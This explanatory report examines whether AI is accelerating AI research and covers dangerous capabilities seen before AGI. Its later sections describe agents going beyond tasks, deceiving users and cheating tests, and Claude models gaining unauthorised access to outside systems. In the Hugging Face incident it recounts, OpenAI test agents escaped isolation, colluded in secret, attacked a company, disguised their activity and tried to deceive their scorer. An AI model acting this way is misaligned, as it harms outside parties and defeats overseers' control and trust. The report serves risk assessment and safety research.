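The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so recursive self-improvement would follow. This process would not necessarily speed up. Each improvement makes researchers more productive, but they use up the easy ideas first, so the next improvement takes more work.

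A simple model shows which effect is stronger. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the quality of their software doubles the research they do per day on the same chips. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

| Returns to research effort | Time for successive doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Result |
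|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months | Progress accelerates |
| r = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 months | Progress holds steady |
| r = ½ | 12, 24, 48, 96 months | Progress fades |

Mathematically, the doublings in the top row become so short that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, but many doublings could happen first. No laboratory has yet run without human researchers, so nobody has measured r under these conditions.

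Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, which makes acceleration harder. Greenblatt guesses that research output grows as labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling the AI workforce with the same chips for experiments would then multiply research output by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the loop would accelerate only if r were above 1/0.55, about 1.8. Developers ease this limit by buying more chips, and better algorithms may also let the same chips run more experiments.

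Tasks left to people can also slow the loop. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If AI does 90% of the research work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job takes 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the time, so it goes about five times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole job would go only ten times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes this argument against a well-known forecast of rapid progress.

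However, the maximum speed-up rises as AI takes over more of the work. If people's share falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum goes from 10 times to 100 times. The speed-up therefore depends mainly on how long the last human tasks take to automate, and on whether those tasks will always need people or are only ones that models haven't learned yet.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, provides the most detailed public data on how far AI speeds up AI research. It divides model development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic found that its model Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals.

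| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up when Claude optimises code that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
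| Cases where Claude's suggested next step beat the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times as fast, so Claude's 52-fold speedup is clearly superhuman. But someone had already set the goal and a program could time every attempt, and AI does best under those conditions.

The comparison of next steps tests judgment more directly. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude that could see how the session turned out judged whether Claude's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude won 64% of the comparisons, but this doesn't show that it has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone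 wrong. The rise from 51% is more useful evidence, since older and newer models faced the same moments.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

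In September Anthropic published a more direct measure of who does the research. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. This estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, as do the success rates for open-ended tasks. If newer models give higher ratings to the same AI work, that could explain part of the rise.

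In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve, on which the odds multiply by the same factor each month, passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Two data points aren't enough to show which curve fits better, and neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks to be automated are the hardest.

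In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By OpenAI's count, agents already do three days' work for every day its researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). But OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably speed up less than such figures suggest, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

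### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon study, tried to estimate by how much. The analysis is his own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one ingredient. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and AI raises their code output by a factor M while everything else they produce stays the same, their total output rises by

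U = M^β

Kwa considers 0.5 a reasonable value for β. With M = 8, U is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The researcher gets less than three times as much done because half the job hasn't changed.

The formula assumes a value for the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. It is low for goods that are needed together, such as left and right shoes, and high for goods that can replace each other, such as butter and margarine. Kwa found that σ hardly affects the result when code output has risen eightfold. If code can't replace other work, people shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for output to rise that much, which frees a lot of their time. If code can replace other work, people spend more time on coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output. The two effects almost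 cancel at an eightfold rise, and cancel exactly when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

They don't cancel at higher values, and Anthropic's output has since grown. In an October securities filing, the company said code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. With that figure, Kwa's equations give a much wider range.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Researcher's total output, with 8 times the code | With 45 times the code |
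|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code needs other work) | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 (code can replace other work) | 2.91 times | 12.2 times |

If code output rises 45-fold, the top row implies that AI has made coding 550 times faster, and the bottom row implies that engineers spend 96% of their time coding. The answer probably lies between the two, but code output is no longer enough to determine where.

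All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code for the same task is now 1.83 times as long, eight times as much code does only 4.4 times as much work. Researchers may also ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks, or spend more time coding because it has become fun. And AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would be costly. Adjusting only for this difference between routine and high-stakes code gives an estimate of 2.33 to 2.66, and also adjusting for longer code lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's own central estimate for the second quarter was about 2.5.

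Research speeds up less than researchers' output rises, because they don't get more computing power for experiments. Eight times as much code, counted as 2.83 times the labour, makes research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. The speedup would be smaller if some of the extra code came from a wordier programming style.

### What surveys of staff can't establish

Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids the problem of counting code. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

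Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company knew what "four times" meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates several meanings:

- Everyone at the company works four times as fast, in meetings and in thought as well as in coding, but without AI.
- The company has four times as many people of the same quality, without AI.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

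The top one, which Greenblatt calls "serial labor acceleration", is worth far more than the others. A company with four times the staff has to coordinate the extra people, and last week's work may include jobs that people took on only because AI made them easy. Greenblatt calculated that a serial labor acceleration of 4 times would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, but in April guessed that the actual factor was only about 1.55.

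People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's trial with open-source programmers, the participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The models were much weaker then and the programmers had little practice with them, but the trial showed that experienced professionals can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report that used a staff survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence because its sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating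 it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence such as its own tests of the model.

METR's May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes a further difficulty for outsiders, which is that Anthropic's case relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. In an account of its own survey that month, METR (2026) called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, since they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise almost impossible to study. Their worst fault is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities, such as how much slower research would be without AI.

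### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then got a much closer look for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The assessment set out to measure whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI.

METR's study of Anthropic lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models themselves. METR could also date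 each model by when most Anthropic employees gained access, which reveals progress that the public sees late or never.

**The index.** The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. To combine many benchmarks into one number, the index assumes that a model's score on each follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Fitting all the results together gives these values. Old and new models can therefore share a scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as overlapping results from other models link those benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so twice the points doesn't mean twice the ability. Acceleration on this index means that models gain more points per year than before.

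Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On METR's graph, the later trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

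Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They based this conclusion partly on evidence that readers can't see.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

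The 80% is a subjective estimate, and it means AI's contribution is less than twofold. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 2, everything else alone would have raised the pace to 1.2. AI raised it from 1.2 to 2, which is an AI research acceleration of about 1.7. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3.

METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that AI could do so soon.

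Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

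Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also admitted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

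There is little sign that Anthropic exaggerated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, its public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and concluded that the public version understated what was happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

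The graph allows other readings. Anthropic's Mythos models are a larger kind than its earlier Opus models, so their arrival may have caused a single jump, after which progress continued at its old speed. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support that account but the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried several other trend lines and found that the data fitted quite well with a jump followed by progress at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier pace. dprkay suspects that the multiple was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. This forum post relies on few data points, but it shows that METR's scores are also consistent with a speed-up smaller than 1.9.

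Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably one of the reasons. How much AI contributed is much less certain. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding did not simply confirm their expectations.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

A doubled pace of research may come with a much larger change in how researchers work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates, through several steps of inference, that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

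1. **AI caused the doubling.** The calculation starts with overall progress at twice its old pace because of AI.
2. **Researchers improve only the software.** Effective compute also grows when developers use more computing power for training. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress and training supplies one third at an unchanged rate, a doubled total requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. If each normally supplies half, the figure is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
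3. **Labour and experiments matter equally.** In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, research output grows with the square root of labour when computing power for experiments keeps to its old trend. To make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, labour must rise by the square of that, which is 4 to 9 times.
4. **Faster progress uses up ideas sooner.** Anthropic has been running at the higher pace for months, so its researchers have already found improvements that would otherwise have come later. The next ones are harder, and it takes more labour to keep the pace the same. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10.

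Cotra compares this to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Having ten times as many employees would achieve much less than such a bubble, and probably no amount of hiring would have sped up Anthropic's research as much.

Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The table leaves out the final step and assumes that two thirds of progress comes from algorithms. Greenblatt considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

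| Pace of progress due to AI | Labour needed if its weight is 0.7 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 4.2 times | 11 times |
| 2 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 21 times |
| 3 times | 7.2 times | 16 times | about 100 times |

If AI's own contribution is 1.7, as METR's attribution suggests, and the weights are equal, researchers need to be only about four times as productive. Accounting for new ideas getting harder to find would raise this figure, but nobody knows by how much.

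Cotra cites informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system as support. In October, staff voting with emoji said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. They have the same weaknesses as the March poll, and staff may have been thinking of the tasks they use AI for most rather than their whole job. The agreement between 10 and 12 could easily be a coincidence.

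The number is less sound than the general conclusion that the researchers sped up by more than the company's overall progress did. That conclusion holds as long as training and experiments depend on computing power that AI doesn't increase.

### Naam's case and the replies to it

A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with Ramez Naam's figures for everyday use inside OpenAI and Google, where the 80% horizon was only about 12 and 9 minutes respectively. An assistant that fails at one in five requests of that length seems unlikely to let a researcher do ten days' work in one. Naam's argument was about measures of ability, but it gives a good reason to doubt any claim about research speed that rests on test scores alone.

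An unreliable assistant can still save a great deal of time if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a job takes a researcher four hours, a model succeeds at it half the time, and each attempt takes 15 minutes to set up and check. The researcher needs two attempts on average, so the job takes half an hour, an eighth of the original time. If each attempt takes two hours to set up and check, the average is four hours and the researcher saves nothing. Much of AI research is closer to the 15-minute case, since a program can measure whether new code trains a model faster. Choosing a research direction is closer to the two-hour case, because it may take months to find out that the choice was wrong.

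Researchers can also run several agents at once, and OpenAI says its researchers often do. The length of a single request is then a poor measure of how much work gets done in a day. Running several agents only helps while people can keep up with the results. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

Part of Naam's criticism doesn't apply to METR's estimate, because the estimate concerns the rate of improvement, which stays the same if tests overstate every model's abilities equally. The estimate also doesn't depend on what employees think of their tools. But tests may overstate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, particularly if developers train for the kinds of task that tests contain. METR lists this as a way its estimate could be wrong. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and progress on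 messier work may have sped up less.

Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against a tenfold increase in labour than against a doubling of the pace of research. They also fit Anthropic's description of Claude as excellent at executing a clear plan and much weaker at deciding what to do. People disagree about whether that weakness matters. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with a major new idea only every few years. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without good judgment about which problems to work on.

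### Whether the acceleration will compound

Doubling the pace of AI research once would shorten the time to superintelligence, but recursive self-improvement requires further increases. Cotra points out that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

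Cotra's point about harder ideas is a reason to doubt the extrapolation. If researchers already need an ever larger boost from AI just to keep progress at twice its old speed, better models may only maintain that speed. For progress to speed up again, AI has to add labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder, which is the same comparison that r describes. A tenfold gain in labour would be alarming because models would have to be very capable to provide it, but it wouldn't by itself show that labour is growing fast enough to speed up progress further.

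Growth in computing power could determine whether AI research accelerates. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which, with an exponent of 0.45, multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year even if AI gives researchers no further help. But much of this growth was already part of the old trend, and it depends on chip factories and power supplies, which AI can't yet expand as quickly as software can be improved.

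The next year of scores should help settle the matter. If the acceleration compounds, Anthropic's models will gain clearly more than 29 points a year on its index. A rate that stays near 29 while Claude leads an ever larger share of the research would suggest that new ideas are getting harder to find, which offsets the extra labour. A return towards 15 would suggest that much of the recent rise was temporary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its earlier report, now gives the company's own version of the index, so outsiders should be able to see whether the same thing happens there. But the error bars are wide enough to hide a moderate change for many months, and outsiders know least about the unreleased models that would show it first.

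## Dangerous skills and conduct seen before AGI

An AI system could cause extreme harm well before AGI arrives. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that policy should follow particular dangerous abilities instead of the arrival of AGI, which they consider too vague to act on. They worry that AI skilled in hacking and virology would let terrorists carry out attacks that only great powers could once manage. They also worry about AI that improves AI and escapes human control.

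Their approach has practical advantages. Evaluators can test whether a model writes working attacks on software without settling whether Brockman or Hassabis is right about AGI. Knowing which dangerous ability a model has also helps people choose a response. If a model could help someone build a dangerous virus, its developer could block such requests and DNA suppliers could screen their orders. People who learned only that AGI had arrived would not know what to do first. Gary Marcus agrees on this much in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, where he calls the question of whether Anthropic's model is AGI a red herring because AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm.

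### What a list of dangerous abilities can miss

The main objection is that many dangers come from general competence, so a list of dangers covers only those somebody has thought of. The model Marcus was discussing, Claude Mythos Preview, is exceptionally good at hacking, but *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes it as a general-purpose language model. Someone who understands code, works patiently and recovers from mistakes already has much of what a hacker needs. The same qualities could make a model dangerous in a field that nobody is testing.

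Hendrycks and colleagues themselves support this objection when they describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". They include "unknown unknowns" among the weapons it might produce, and evaluators can't write tests for weapons no one has imagined.

Some dangers may not depend on a dangerous skill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six kinds of catastrophe. AI companies typically test for abilities related to three of them: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and sudden loss of control. The other three are gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. People might gradually lose control, for example, by handing over one decision after another to systems that make each of them well, using skills that could each be useful and harmless on their own.

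This objection doesn't make the arrival of AGI a better trigger for policy. Evaluators can track general competence through measures such as time horizons. A large rise would be a good reason to look for dangers missing from the list, but tests of particular abilities would still be the better guide to which safeguards a model needs.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Researchers can find abilities worth testing by starting from a catastrophe and working backwards. Chin divides each catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with advanced biological skills, the event is the release of a disease agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Only the hazard exists before anyone is hurt. It may never lead to harm, since the same skills are useful in medical research.

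Evaluators can break the hazard down further into the steps of an attack. To take over a company's network, an attacker has to find a way in, extend its access and reach the target. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for such skills since 2023, making the tests harder as models improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. In attack simulations, it has to carry out a series of steps across a simulated network.

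AISI scores the simulations by the average number of steps a model completes, so partial attacks count toward the score. On a simulation called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it in any of its 10 attempts. The security company Irregular has a similar test that counts only complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 36.7%.

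The individual steps of an attack matter for early warning because a model's chance of completing the whole attack depends on its success rate at each one. If an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each independently with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p¹⁰. Its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p¹⁰)ᵏ.

| Success rate at each step | Complete attack in one attempt | At least one complete attack in ten attempts |
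|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 70% | 3% | 25% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |

Scores for individual steps reveal progress toward a complete attack much earlier than counts of complete attacks do. If the success rate at each step rose from zero to 70%, an evaluator who counted only complete attacks would see almost none. A further rise to 90% would then make at least one complete attack in ten attempts nearly certain.

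In a real attack, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder, and a model may find a route that the testers left out. A score of zero in ten attempts is also weak evidence that a model can't do something, because a model that succeeds a fifth of the time would still fail all ten about one time in nine.

### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Hacking is the clearest recent case of a dangerous ability appearing before any agreed arrival of AGI. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. According to CSIS, the model had independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Mythos and the Evolving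 Cyber Landscape*, the AI policy think tank IAPS urged governments to treat such abilities as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

Others suspected hype, partly because outsiders couldn't try the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two skills that Anthropic had announced together, finding flaws and exploiting them. An attacker needs both, because after noticing a weakness in a program they must still work out how to use it to make the program do something it shouldn't.

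The jump in AI models' ability to exploit flaws was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On that trend, a model like Mythos Preview would have arrived in about November, so an organisation that planned to have defences ready by then would have been about seven months late.

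The jump was also easy to miss. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic released in April was much stronger, but several benchmarks were too easy to show the difference. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already public and had caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence about attackers and defences, but little evidence about what Mythos Preview could do.

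It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But their search was also far better funded, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

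The best test case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview may be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. Its main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws were serious. Both matter because people have to check whatever a model reports.

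The restricted release gave defenders a short head start. Nine weeks later, Anthropic's June 2026 announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* introduced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

### Skill and inclination

A hacking score measures how well a model can hack when someone asks it to. It doesn't measure the model's inclinations, which are what it tends to do when it has a choice, including whether it goes beyond its instructions. A dangerous skill is enough for misuse, because a person supplies the intent, but harm from misalignment also requires a model that is inclined to act harmfully.

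Skill usually rises from one generation of models to the next, but the inclination to misbehave depends on training, instructions and circumstances, so a new model may behave better or worse than the last. Inclination is also harder to test than skill, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

There is now plenty of evidence that AI agents misbehave. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the risks from AI agents that these companies use internally. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their users, or both. On the hardest test tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating.

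Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as was then standard in such tests, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models were off.

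Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believes its target is fictional may attack it without being inclined to harm anyone real, so these cases are stronger evidence of skill and careless testing than of an inclination to cause harm.

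These incidents also show how long a sign can go unnoticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It discovered the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million records, examined the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. Four incidents in 481 million records don't give a useful rate of misconduct, because the model may have had no opportunity to do anything similar in most of them.

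### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic has become slightly less confident that its models' conduct is safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment "low".

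In the August argument, Anthropic says its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm without being noticed. It expects little harm from the bad tendencies it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe ones that appear in all situations. It believes monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining risks from leading to a catastrophe. It acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

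METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but not with much of the argument for it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

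METR's review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

METR rated the risk low because models can't yet do enough harm. That reason matters more than the rating, because each improvement makes such models less safe, whereas models with good inclinations might stay safe as they became more capable. Time horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, so a low rating for July's models gives little reassurance about the models of next July.

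### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this happened during ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they found ways to communicate, got online and attacked outside companies, though no person had told them to. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only internally.

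METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other and 700 of them took part in the attack. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, an agent had disguised what it was doing.

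The agents were trying to pass the test, and within four hours they had found a way to get the answer to any task by cheating, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had got the answer, so they spent days trying to deceive it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had got their answers.

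The agents' inclination to attack other systems depended on circumstances. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. But some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking tasks with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A model's behaviour in one setting can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

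There had been several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's own account give these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Time before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents | 60 days |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access | About 6 weeks |
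| June 27 | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue | 2 weeks |
| July 4 | The agents' activity caused an outage, after which OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing | 1 week |

Six weeks would have been enough time to stop a test, but the people who dealt with the July outage didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May, and nobody understood what the signs meant together. OpenAI was already using automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

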